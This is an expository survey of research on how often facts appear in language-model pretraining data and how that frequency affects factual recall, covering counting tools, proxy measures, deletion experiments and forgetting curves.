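# Pretraining term frequency and how well language models learn facts and skills

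## What is counted in pretraining data, and how

Most of a language model's factual knowledge comes from a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and the model tends to be more accurate about whatever that text repeats often. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three models released in 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) the title and year of a paper and asked who wrote it. They measured the error rate as the share of wrong or missing names among all the names in the answer and the true author list combined. It was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. They hypothesize that the rates differ because the training text mentioned the highly cited papers more often. Testing this requires a way to count those mentions.

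The counts come from the pretraining corpus, the text used in the first and largest stage of training. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters so that it better predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the corpus. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet act as an assistant. Post-training on conversations and on human preferences between answers then turns the base model into an assistant.

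Researchers usually test factual knowledge with closed-book question answering, in which the model must answer from its parameters, without reference documents. A base model may not respond to a bare question with an answer, so researchers put a few solved examples before the question. This is called few-shot prompting, and it doesn't change the parameters.

A fact here consists of a subject, a relation and an object. The running example, (Dante, born in, Florence), comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023).

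Facts are very unevenly spread. Word and concept frequencies roughly follow a Zipfian distribution, in which the frequency of the k-th most common item is proportional to k^(−α). Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, estimated the exponent α at 1.23 from 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works. At that value, the most common concept appears about 17 times as often as the tenth and about 4,900 times as often as the thousandth. The exponent was near 1.0 for broad fields and between 3 and 4 for niche topics, so frequency falls much faster within a speciality.

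The long tail consists of the very many items that appear infrequently, and where it begins is a matter of choice. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found no agreed definition in the literature they surveyed. They use the term to cover rare entities, specialist expertise, low-resource languages and thinly documented history, and they regard low frequency as necessary but not sufficient.

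### From strings to entities to training batches

The simplest method is to search for strings. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) measured how often numbers occur in the Pile, an English corpus of about 800 gigabytes. They split the text at white space and counted every integer of fewer than seven digits. For pairs of terms, they counted the places where both appeared within a five-word window, in either order. The same procedure would find "Dante was born in Florence" but miss "Dante Alighieri, the poet who wrote the *Divine Comedy*, came from Florence", because too many words separate the two names. A wider window would catch that sentence, but it would also include more passages in which the names are unrelated.

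Counting strings works fairly well for numbers, since 24 is nearly always written "24". People and places are harder to count this way. The poet Dante is also called "Alighieri", and many other people have the first name "Dante". "Florence" can refer to the city or to Florence Nightingale.

Kandpal and colleagues therefore counted entities. An entity linker finds names in text and matches each one to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" both lead to the poet. They ran a linker called DBpedia Spotlight over five corpora: the Pile, C4, OpenWebText, a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and the English part of ROOTS, the corpus behind the BLOOM models. Processing the 2.1 terabytes took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. For each entity, they stored a list of the documents that mention it. The count for the Dante fact is the number of documents on both the Dante and Florence lists. Kandpal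 and colleagues call these relevant documents.

The researchers also ran the test questions through the linker. "In what city was the poet Dante born?" comes with several accepted answers, including "Florence", "City of Florence" and "Italy". They took the most frequent entity among the answers, then the entity in the question that shared the most documents with it. They discarded a question if the linker found no entity in the question or none in the answers. They also discarded it if the two entities shared no documents, which they attributed to a linking error. That explanation was probably right in most cases, but discarding these questions meant that a fact with no support in the corpus could not enter the sample.

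Counting pairs of entities takes much more work than counting single ones, so Kandpal and colleagues tested whether it was necessary. Across all questions, accuracy also correlated with the number of documents that mention only the question entity or only the answer entity. These simpler counts no longer correlated with accuracy for questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. For example, a million mentions of Florence may not help a model learn that a minor poet came from there.

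Counting the documents that contain two terms can overstate how often those terms appear together in training. The training software cuts documents into sequences of fixed length and feeds them to the model in batches. If a cut falls between "Dante" and "Florence", the two names share a document but not a training sequence. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that counts within the sequences. The tool requires rebuilding the batches in their original order, which the developers of the open OLMo models made possible. Searching roughly two trillion tokens for about 10,000 terms took about a day on 900 processors.

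The tool can also give counts for any point in training. OLMo's developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, so Merullo and colleagues could count how many times a subject and its object had appeared together after 41 billion tokens, 104 billion, and so on up to two trillion. A count over the whole corpus would include text that an early checkpoint had not yet been trained on. The choice of counting method matters much less for the finished model. When they plotted their batch counts against whole-document counts, the line of best fit had a slope of 0.94, because whole-document counts are slightly higher. They could not reconstruct GPT-J's batches, so they used document counts for that model and regarded them as a good approximation.

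### Search indexes over open corpora

Few researchers have three weeks of machine time for each new list of facts, but a search index only has to process the corpus once. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a platform called WIMBD, short for the paper's title, *What's In My Big Data?*, to analyse ten corpora totalling more than 35 terabytes. Its search half runs on Elasticsearch, a search engine with an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. A query for "Dante" together with "Florence" compares the lists for the two words. The entity method works in much the same way, but it indexes identified people and places instead of words.

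infini-gram, which Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, introduced, rests on a different structure, the suffix array. Imagine every position in the corpus as the start of a text that runs on to the end. The suffix array lists all these positions in the alphabetical order of the texts that begin there. All positions that begin with "Dante was born in Florence" then stand side by side in the list. The program finds the first and the last of them by repeated halving, and the distance between the two is the count. For a list of 1.4 trillion positions each search takes only about forty halvings. On a corpus of that size Liu and colleagues measured an average of under 20 milliseconds per count, whether the string was one token long or a thousand. The index takes up seven bytes per token, three and a half times the size of the tokenised text. Their indexes together covered five trillion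 tokens.

Infini-gram's searches are fast, but their counts can mislead. *API Endpoint*, the documentation of its public search service, explains that a query for two strings joined by AND finds them only if they lie within 100 tokens of each other, or within 1,000 if the user raises the limit. If either string has more than 50,000 matches, the service estimates the count from a random sample, and the estimate can be zero even for a pair as ordinary as "birds" and "oil". "University of Washington" has 2.3 million matches in RedPajama, an open imitation of the data used to train Meta's first LLaMA model, so "Florence" would almost certainly trigger sampling. A count of zero for "Dante" AND "Florence" would therefore not show that the corpus never mentions them together.

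Infini-gram matches follow token boundaries, and a tokeniser may split "Dante" differently from "dante", or from the same word after a space. *Counting Clues* (2025), which uses infini-gram to relate possible diagnoses to clinical concepts, therefore joins the original, lower-case and capitalised spellings with OR, each with and without a leading space. It searches within the full 1,000-token window. Elasticsearch can instead store a text in both normalised and exact form, so users can choose whether a search is case-sensitive (*Getting Your Indices in a Row*, 2025).

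A later tool can index more text but can't count how often two terms appear in the same document. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compress the text and the index together, reducing the index to 44% of the size of the corpus. They used it to index 46 terabytes of internet text. The tool's documentation, *API Endpoint*, lists seven monthly web crawls from January to July 2025, far more recent than the Pile. The service accepts only single strings and is case-sensitive, so it can count exact matches of "Dante was born in Florence" but not documents that mention both names.

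Counts include duplicate text, whichever tool produces them. Elazar and colleagues found that about half of the documents in RedPajama were exact duplicates of others, as were more than 60% of those in the Pile, whose makers repeated some sources on purpose. If the model trained on the copies, they should be counted, because each one is another chance to learn the fact. But if the developers removed duplicates before training, a count on the raw corpus may be far too high, especially for facts that appear in boilerplate.

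### When the names appear but the fact does not

All methods that count pairs assume that a text mentioning both the subject and the object of a fact, such as Dante and Florence, probably states the fact, in this case that Dante was born there. An earlier study had found that such texts often do state the fact, and Kandpal and colleagues built on that finding. They also checked the assumption by hand, reading one randomly chosen document counted as relevant for each of 300 question-and-answer pairs from TriviaQA. Of these documents, 33% held enough information to answer the question. Another 27% held something relevant but not enough, as when a page names the architect of the Chrysler Building without mentioning that it was the tallest brick building in the world in 1930. The remaining 40% were of no use.

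So if a fact has 30 relevant documents, perhaps ten of them state it, on average. This does little harm to a comparison between common and rare facts as long as the share is about the same at every frequency. But the share may differ between relations. Dante was both born in Florence and exiled from it, and counting how often the two names appear together gives the same number for both facts, however the window is adjusted.

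The hand check also covers only documents that the linker selected, which may exclude a page that refers to the poet only as "the author of the *Inferno*". Such omissions lower a count and stray co-occurrences raise it, but the two errors probably don't cancel for any particular fact.

### When the training text is secret

Counting terms in pretraining data requires access to the corpus, which the developers of most leading commercial models do not release. Researchers use proxies instead. For people and places, one possible proxy is the number of visits to a Wikipedia article. Visit counts are public and easy to collect, but they measure how much people read about a subject, not how much text about it a model could learn from. A film star in the news may draw millions of readers to one page, while a medieval poet with far fewer visitors may be the subject of many books.

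For scientific topics, Smith and colleagues used the number of scholarly works in OpenAlex whose title or abstract matched the topic as a proxy for its frequency in pretraining data. The counts ranged from about 1.2 million for climate change to 32 for school dropout prevention in rural areas. When asked for real and relevant references, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model they tested, scored 0.90 out of 1 on the first topic and 0.43 on the second. The proxy does not distinguish between papers that repeat the same facts and papers that add new facts that each appear once. Smith and colleagues account for this by assuming that the frequency of an individual fact grows as S^δ, where S is the number of works and δ is at most 1. If δ were 0.5, the 37,500-fold difference in works between the two topics would correspond to a roughly 190-fold difference in the frequency of each fact. They could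 not measure δ because they had no access to any of the training corpora.

Zhong and colleagues used a paper's citation count as their proxy and tested it against text. For about 6,000 papers, they collected the number of Google results for the title and authors, and used infini-gram to search two open corpora for the title together with the first author. Both measures rose with citations, and papers with fewer than five citations hardly appeared in the corpora. The raw numbers were erratic. An uncited paper by H. White, "Is this tragic or comic", returned 49.3 million Google results because its short title matches so much other text, and Zhong and colleagues had to discard the top fifth of results at each citation level. They concluded that citations were the steadier measure. That seems fair for ranking papers, but reference lists often shorten names to initials or "et al.", so a much-cited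 paper may circulate widely without the full names used in the test.

Researchers can also estimate term frequencies from the model itself, if its parameters are public. Merullo and colleagues measured how well a linear map reproduces the model's step from a subject to its object, and trained a predictor to estimate frequencies from these measurements. They fitted it on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J. About 65% of its estimates of how often an object's name occurs were within a factor of ten of the true count, against 31% for guessing the average. For the joint frequency of subject and object, the figures were 76% and 57%. When they fitted the predictor on GPT-J and applied it to OLMo, 68% of its joint frequency estimates were within that range, against 67% for guessing the average. Individual estimates can be far off. The predictor fitted on OLMo estimated that "Princess Diana" occurred 5,826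 times with Prince William as the subject and 131 times with Prince Harry, while the true count was 27,094.

When a model's pretraining corpus is secret, the last resort is to count in an open corpus and assume that the two are similar. Decent evidence supports this assumption. Kandpal and colleagues compared the relevant-document counts for TriviaQA questions across their five corpora and found rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, where 1 would mean that two corpora rank the questions in the same order. The lowest correlations all involved Wikipedia, which is much smaller than the other corpora and covers a single genre. Facts that are common in one collection of English text seem to be common in the others.

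Some of that agreement comes from shared material, since the Pile contains a copy of Wikipedia and a successor to OpenWebText. TriviaQA also leans towards facts with between about 100 and 100,000 supporting documents in the Pile, so the correlations are weaker evidence about facts with only two or three. A rank correlation also compares only the order of the counts, not their sizes. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, compared word frequencies in four corpora, including C4 and OpenWebText. All four contained nearly every word used in the benchmarks, but those words made up different shares of the text in each corpus. Kim and colleagues trained models of the same design on the different corpora, and the scores reflected these differences. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did best on science questions, while those trained on C4 did better on two tests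 of everyday common sense.

A count in an open corpus can therefore support the claim that a closed model's training data mentioned Dante's birthplace more often than that of a forgotten contemporary. It is weak evidence for absolute counts, and so for any claim about how many documents a closed model needs to learn a fact. Kandpal and colleagues had this problem with GPT-3, whose training data OpenAI never released. They scaled their OpenWebText counts up to the presumed size of GPT-3's corpus and, because of the uncertainty, reported the results only in an appendix.

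## Why models fail on facts that few documents state

When a model's pretraining corpus is open, researchers can compare how often each fact appears in it with the model's answers. Kandpal and colleagues did this for two families of models released in 2021 and 2022. The GPT-Neo family, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile, ranges from 125 million to 20 billion parameters and includes GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. The BLOOM family, from the open collaboration BigScience, ranges from 560 million to 176 billion parameters. BLOOM was trained on text in many languages, but Kandpal and colleagues tested it only in English.

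The questions came from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, which consists of queries that people typed into Google. Each prompt included four solved examples, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched one of the accepted answers. Kandpal and colleagues sorted the questions into bins by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and so on) and plotted the average accuracy for each bin with at least 500 questions.

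On TriviaQA, the accuracy of the largest BLOOM model rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents to above 55% on those with about 10,000, or roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase. If the slope were even, the 90 documents that take a fact from 10 to 100 would help as much as the 9,000 that take it from 1,000 to 10,000. Accuracy rose with document count for every model in both families, and it also rose on Natural Questions, where it was lower overall. On TriviaQA questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

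Counts of single entities probably predict accuracy because common entities appear alongside other entities more often. A famous city shares more documents with any given poet than a village does, so the city's count partly reflects how often the pair appears together. That would explain why single-entity counts stop predicting accuracy among questions whose two entities share fewer than five documents, where the pair count hardly varies. This test is rough because accuracy also varies little in that group, where it is low throughout. But the result fits the view that a model learns a poet's birthplace from texts that connect the poet and the city.

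The name used in the question also matters. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the frequency of an entity from the frequency of each of its names. For example, "Dante Alighieri" and "Alighieri" refer to the same poet but have different counts. In Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, both frequencies correlated with accuracy, but entity frequency did so more strongly. Evidently the model combines much, but not all, of what it learns about a person under different names.

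### Are rare questions simply harder?

Frequency may not be the cause of these failures. Questions about obscure people could be harder because they are longer, more ambiguous or more specialised. In that case a model would do badly on them however often the facts appeared in its training text.

Kandpal and colleagues first compared the models' trend with human performance. For some of the Natural Questions, five annotators had each marked an answer. The researchers treated four of these as the accepted answers, scored the fifth against them, and plotted human accuracy by number of relevant documents. Human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the trend in the models. They think this is because questions about rare entities tend to be simple factual ones and the Wikipedia articles about those entities are shorter and easier to search.

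The annotators had those articles in front of them, however, so the comparison measures how well they read. People answering from memory would probably also do better on Dante than on an obscure contemporary of his. The human results make it unlikely that the rare questions are badly worded or have disputed answers, but they don't show that rare facts are as easy to remember as common ones.

For a closer comparison, Kandpal and colleagues tested the same GPT-Neo models with and without a 300-word passage from the right Wikipedia article, centred on the answer. The passage raised accuracy sharply, most of all on questions about rare facts. With it, accuracy fell slightly as the number of relevant documents grew, as it had for the annotators. So the models could understand the rare questions and answer them when given the fact. This doesn't fully explain why they fail without the passage, because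 an unusual surname may be hard to produce from memory but easy to copy.

The best way to tell whether a lack of relevant documents causes these failures, rather than the difficulty of the questions, is to change the training text and keep the same questions. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a filtered crawl of the web. They then grouped TriviaQA questions by their number of relevant documents, drew 100 from each group, deleted all the relevant documents for those questions from C4, and trained a second model on the remaining text. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, while both did about equally badly on questions that had few. Because both models answered the same questions, question difficulty can't explain the difference.

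The deletions removed about 30% of C4, which complicates the result. Hardly any of that came from rare facts, because 100 questions with at most 10 documents each account for at most 1,000 documents. The rest came from documents about very common entities, which also contained a great deal of text on other subjects. Both models made a single pass through their data, so the second one also trained for 30% fewer steps and was somewhat worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing the models only on questions whose documents they had deleted. But a weaker model would probably lose some accuracy on those questions even if the documents had been kept. Training a third model on C4 minus a random 30% would have shown how much.

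The small loss on rare questions is also hard to interpret, because the first model answered so few of them correctly that the second could not do much worse. With 100 questions per bin, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the difference between the two ends of the scale is more reliable than any difference between neighbouring bins. The experiment is good evidence that a model needs documents about a fact to answer questions on it. It is weaker evidence of how much each additional document helps, because the researchers removed either all the documents for a fact or none.

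### Popularity and the kind of fact

Kandpal's counts require both the corpus and the answer, but someone who wants to know in advance whether to trust a model has only the question. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, therefore looked at the subject and the relation, which can both be identified from the question. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

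Existing question sets mostly covered well-known subjects, so they built a new one, PopQA. They took facts of 16 relation types from Wikidata, an open database, and put each into a fixed template such as "Who was the director of [subject]?", which produced about 14,000 questions. They oversampled popular subjects because a random draw would have contained almost only obscure ones. They tested ten models from before 2023, ranging from 1.3 billion parameters to the size of GPT-3, and accepted any response that contained a correct answer.

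GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, and GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, answered 25%. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, they answered only 19% and 16% correctly, while a model with 6 billion parameters answered 15%. Most of the larger models' advantage therefore came from subjects that many people look up. The correlation between the logarithm of a subject's popularity and a correct answer was about 0.4 for the strongest version of GPT-3 and about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model tested. A correlation of 0.4 helps identify questions that a model is more likely to get wrong, but it is too weak to predict most individual answers.

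The link between popularity and accuracy was much stronger for some relations than for others. For directors, authors and occupations, accuracy was fairly low and, in the larger models, rose clearly with popularity. For countries and sports, accuracy was high and popularity made little difference. Mallen and colleagues attribute this to guessing. A model can often guess a nationality from a name, and where few answers are possible, it can give the most common one, such as "red" for a colour. The title of an obscure film gives no clue to its director. Asked who directed *The White Suit*, GPT-3 named Sachin Kundalkar instead of Lazar Ristovski.

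Models also get facts wrong by guessing from names. When asked which country Pierre is in, GPT-3 answered France, but the question was about the city in South Dakota. In EntityQuestions, an older question set that Mallen and colleagues also used, many of the least popular questions about capitals contain their own answer. For example, the capital of the canton of Marseille-Belsunce is Marseille. Accuracy on the capital questions was high for obscure subjects, lower for moderately popular ones and high again for famous ones. A test built from guessable relations will therefore overstate what a model knows about rare subjects and make frequency look less important than it is.

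In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked a similar question using a wider range of sources. Their 18,171 questions cover films, books, academic research and general knowledge, the last drawn from the database DBpedia. They ranked the entities of each type by popularity, measured by votes or page views or, where these were missing, by the number of recorded facts or works. The head contains the most popular entities, which together account for a third of total popularity. The torso contains those that account for the next third, and the tail contains the rest. For films and other titles on IMDb, the head has 767 entries, the torso 4,113 and the tail about 7.5 million.

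They tested 16 models, told them to reply "unsure" when in doubt, and had ChatGPT mark the answers. In a sample of 840, its marks agreed with human judgement 98% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two models released in 2023, GPT-4 and Meta's open 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Questions | GPT-4, head | GPT-4, torso | GPT-4, tail | Llama 2, head | Llama 2, torso | Llama 2, tail |
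|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 59.3 | 55.0 | 10.9 | 39.2 | 33.9 | 10.7 |
| Books | 22.8 | 24.3 | 16.9 | 15.0 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| Academic research | 15.8 | 10.5 | 3.9 | 12.9 | 11.1 | 5.3 |
| General knowledge | 47.6 | 36.5 | 27.3 | 9.9 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| All | 40.3 | 33.4 | 19.0 | 16.2 | 13.2 | 6.1 |

Accuracy falls from head to tail in nearly every domain, with a slight exception for GPT-4 on books. It also differs greatly between domains. GPT-4 did not do much better on the best-known scholars, papers and journals than on the least-known films. Head and tail are relative to each domain, and a scholar can be famous among scholars without appearing in much of the web. Even on the most popular tenth of the head questions, GPT-4's accuracy was only 46%.

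GPT-4's accuracy fell partly because it declined to answer more often. It gave no answer to about 36% of head questions and about 65% of tail questions, and its share of wrong answers fell from 23.3% to 15.9%. Llama 2 declined about as often in the tail as in the head, and its share of wrong answers rose from 30.3% to 38.6%. Whether a model declines to answer or gives a false answer about a rare fact therefore depends on the model as well as the fact. Sun and colleagues suspect that differences in later training explain why the models behave differently.

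Sun and colleagues also ranked the relations in the general questions by how many DBpedia facts use each one. A relation's frequency had no consistent effect. GPT-4 did better on common relations than on rare ones (42.9% against 36.8%), while ChatGPT did worse (18.6% against 22.3%). Sun and colleagues point out that a rare relation is usually still easy to understand from its name, and that facts recorded under rare relations often concern famous entities. Together with the PopQA results, this suggests that how well a model does on a relation depends much more on how easily it can guess the answer than on how common the relation is.

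### The same facts in twelve languages

A fact can be common in one language and nearly absent in another, so comparing languages is another way to study the effect of frequency. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo-7B, an open model from 2024, on the same 1,197 facts in twelve languages written in seven scripts. They tested checkpoints up to 1.7 trillion tokens of training. For each fact and language, they counted the documents in the model's mostly English training corpus that contained both the subject and the object as written in that language.

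English recall reached about 80% after roughly 209 billion tokens and barely improved after that. Across all languages, the logarithm of a fact's frequency correlated at 0.93 with the rate of correct recall. This relationship was weak after 41 billion tokens but strong by 125 billion. Within each language, more frequent facts were also recalled more reliably, and recall was almost perfect for Russian facts that appeared in more than 1,000 documents.

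These results need some care. The figure of 0.93 relates frequency to an average rate of recall, which smooths out differences between individual facts. It also combines languages, and English has far higher counts and accuracy than, say, Arabic. The near-perfect recall of frequent Russian facts rests on few cases. After Liu and colleagues removed facts whose names were identical in another of the languages, only 21 of the remaining 1,084 Russian facts appeared in at least 201 documents.

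Liu and colleagues also tried to predict from frequency alone whether the model would recall each fact. For every language, they chose the frequency threshold that best separated recalled facts from the others, and on the reduced sets this rule was right between 59% and 84% of the time. Always predicting the more common outcome did almost as well. The largest gain over that baseline was in Spanish, at 59% against 53%. In English, both methods were right about 82% of the time. In Arabic, where the model recalled 210 of 1,197 facts, the rule got only one more fact right than always predicting failure. Frequent facts are more likely to be recalled on average in every language, but a fact's frequency in its own language is a poor guide to whether the model will recall that particular fact.

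Of the 336 facts the model recalled in the reduced Russian set, 319 appeared in fewer than 201 documents. Liu and colleagues attribute such cases to transfer from English, where the same facts are common. Latin-script languages seem to benefit most widely, since many names are the same as in English or similar. Bulgaria, for example, is "Bulgària" in Catalan and "Bulgaristan" in Turkish. Script seems to matter more than ancestry for this transfer. Recall in Greek, a relative of English, stopped improving early in training, while recall in Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet, kept rising.

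They also compared the model's internal representation of each question with that of its English translation. The two were more alike for rare facts that the model got right than for those it got wrong, and the difference appeared after about 50,000 of the 400,000 training steps. This would be expected if the model were drawing on the English fact, but guessing could also explain at least some of the cases. The correct answers on rare facts were concentrated in relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion, where a guess can often be right. Separating the two explanations would require retraining the model without the English documents, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not manipulate the corpus.

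### What newer models repeat

Researchers have again found the link between frequency and accuracy in models from 2025 and 2026, although none of the studies below removed documents and retrained a model. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) came closest to repeating Kandpal's design in *NanoKnow*. They used nanochat, a family of small models trained on FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus of educational web pages. For each question, they retrieved up to 100 candidate documents, kept those that contained the answer, and had another language model check whether the surrounding text answered the question. This removes many of the stray co-occurrences that inflate Kandpal's counts.

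The models with 1.9 and 2.2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions answered by more than 50 documents as on questions answered by 1 to 5. The models with 561 million parameters did not show a difference this large, but they answered less than 2% of the questions correctly. Gu and colleagues also kept the questions for which they found no document, which Kandpal and colleagues had discarded. On these, a 1.9-billion-parameter model scored 0.8% for Natural Questions and 1.5% for a second set, SQuAD, compared with 19.6% and 11.4% on questions that at least one document answered. Some of the questions without a document are unfair because the answer depends on when they are asked, such as one about "last year's" basketball champion. Still, a model of this size seems to answer almost no questions correctly unless its corpus states the answer.

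For larger commercial models, researchers have to use popularity as a stand-in for training frequency. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) evaluates longer answers about rivers, natural disasters and cars. In English, every model tested was most accurate on the most popular entities and least accurate on the least popular. GPT-5's factuality scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 for the most popular entities and from 0.50 to 0.63 for the least popular. In Smith and colleagues' study of references to scholarly works, topic frequency and model size together explained 60% of the variation in recall quality across 16 models.

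*Beyond Questions* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. It divides entities into three popularity groups by their number of Wikidata statements and measures both recall, the share of the expected facts that a model produces, and precision, the share of its claims that are correct. DeepSeek V3.2 scored higher on both measures for the most popular group than for the least popular. GPT-5.4 had higher recall for the most popular group (0.47 versus 0.34) but lower precision (0.62 versus 0.69), and a single accuracy figure would hide these opposite differences. Llama 4 Scout produced less than a tenth of the expected facts in every group.

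When a model answers a closed-book question about a rare fact incorrectly, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it from that question. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish these cases in 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and asked it to complete the sentence in one task and answer a question about the fact in another. The fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either task. To test recall, they asked four questions without the text, two in each direction. For example, they asked which band first played at the Boardwalk club and where Oasis played its first concert. The fact counted as recalled only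 if the model succeeded on all four questions. Success on any task meant that more than half of the gradable responses were correct.

By this measure GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, yet they failed to recall 25 to 33% of them when they had to answer immediately. Popular and rare facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage but often by more than 25 in recall. When the models could write out intermediate reasoning before answering, they recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and rare facts were among those that gained most. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the failures in Kandpal's and Mallen's studies, usually attributed to missing knowledge, occurred largely because the models couldn't recall facts they had stored.

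That conclusion is convincing for the strongest recent models, though the tests are somewhat biased towards it. The storage test is lenient and nearly every fact passes it, so it can show little difference between popular and rare facts. The recall test is strict and includes reversed questions, which models answer less accurately. The rare facts come from seldom-visited Wikipedia pages, which developers very probably include in their corpora, whereas facts that appear only on an obscure website may be missing altogether. Calderon and colleagues also found that smaller models store fewer of the facts, so BLOOM and GPT-Neo may never have stored many of the rare facts they got wrong.

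## How repeated exposure stores a fact in a model

A model stores a fact in its parameters in small increments. At each pretraining step, called a gradient step, the software takes a batch of text, computes how to change each parameter to make the next tokens in that batch more probable, and moves each one slightly in that direction. If one of the texts states that Dante was born in Florence, the step makes "Florence" a little more probable after "Dante was born in". Each such occasion is called an exposure. The next batches cover other subjects, and their gradient steps change the same parameters again, which undoes part of the gain.

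### What one exposure adds, and how fast it fades

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) measured both effects using facts no model could have seen before. GPT-4 wrote 120 passages about invented things, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. The researchers then resumed training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens, adding the passages to otherwise normal batches. They inserted 40 of the passages once, another 40 ten times in identical wording, and the remaining 40 ten times in different paraphrases, with 100 steps between exposures.

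After each training step, the researchers measured the log probability of the final words of test sentences. (A rise of 0.7 in the natural logarithm doubles the probability.) Some test sentences came straight from the passage, some reworded it, and some could be completed only by combining several of its statements. The log probability jumped after every exposure to the passage, then fell until the next one. The jump was largest for sentences taken from the passage and smallest for those that required combining statements.

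The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the smaller one. Training a model for longer, from 170 billion tokens to 1.5 trillion, made no clear difference to how much it learned from one exposure. Chang and colleagues infer that a larger corpus helps mainly by providing more exposures to more facts, and that common facts should therefore appear in a model's answers earlier in training. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the frequency of facts drove most of the improvement in OLMo-7B's recall over pretraining.

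To describe forgetting, Chang and colleagues took the gain that remained shortly after the last exposure and tracked what share of it survived. They call the result a power law, but the line they fitted is a logarithmic decline. With t for the number of steps since the peak, the surviving share is roughly

R(t) = 1 − a · log₁₀ t

where a is the share of the gain lost with each tenfold increase in steps. For the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, trained on paraphrases and tested on reworded sentences, a was 0.23. About 23% of the gain disappears between the first step and the tenth, another 23% by the hundredth, and so on. The fitted line reaches zero after about 87 billion tokens, or 21,000 steps.

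Repeating identical text produced larger jumps than paraphrasing it, but the gains tended to fade faster. About 1,100 steps after the last exposure, the two gains were nearly equal. At the middle checkpoint, the decay constant a on the original sentences was 0.25 for identical text and 0.21 for paraphrased text. On reworded sentences the difference was smaller (0.25 against 0.23), and there was none at the last checkpoint. Chang and colleagues suggest that slower forgetting explains why removing duplicates from a corpus improves models, but the effect seems too small and uneven to be the whole explanation.

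The researchers also cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128. Each exposure then produced a larger gain, presumably because one passage made up more of the gradient, but the gain vanished after about 2.5 billion tokens instead of 87 billion. Most of this 35-fold drop comes from measuring in tokens, because the smaller batch uses one-sixteenth as many per step. Measured in steps, the gain still vanished sooner, after about 9,000 instead of 21,000. The researchers also reset the optimiser (the part of the software that turns gradients into parameter changes), which may have contributed.

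### A fact in 50 documents and a fact in 5,000

Suppose that 50 documents in a corpus of two trillion tokens state where a minor poet was born. At 4 million tokens per step, training takes 500,000 steps, so the fact comes up about once every 10,000 steps. If a is 0.23, only 8% of the gain from one exposure remains by the next (1 − 0.23 × log₁₀(10,000) = 0.08).

If 5,000 documents state the fact, the interval shrinks to 100 steps, and 54% of the gain from one exposure is left when the next one comes. What is left from many earlier exposures then adds up. The table gives this total just before a new exposure, once it has stopped changing from one exposure to the next, as a multiple of the gain from a single exposure. The calculation assumes that every exposure adds the same amount and that each gain fades along the same curve.

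| Documents stating the fact | Steps between exposures | Share of one gain left at the next exposure | Accumulated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10,000 | 8% | 0.09 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 31% | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 54% | 22 |

The fact in 5,000 documents accumulates about 240 times as much gain in log probability as the fact in 50. If one exposure raised the log probability by 0.3 (an illustrative value), the first fact would end up about 700 times as probable as at the start, and the second only about 3% more probable. With fewer than about 24 documents, the average interval between exposures would exceed 21,000 steps, and each gain would disappear before the next exposure. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest interval at which gains can still accumulate. A fact that comes up less often than that would never be learned, however long training lasted.

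These numbers are rough estimates. Chang and colleagues tracked forgetting for about 1,500 steps, so both the 8% and the threshold are extrapolated well beyond the data. The 8% left after 10,000 steps would be 20% with the slope from the earlier checkpoint and 16% with the slope from the later one. The team also measured how the combined gain from ten exposures faded, and the gain from a single exposure may fade differently. They note that the true threshold probably varies between facts, for example with the number of related facts in the corpus. Their experiments measured probabilities and did not test what the models would answer.

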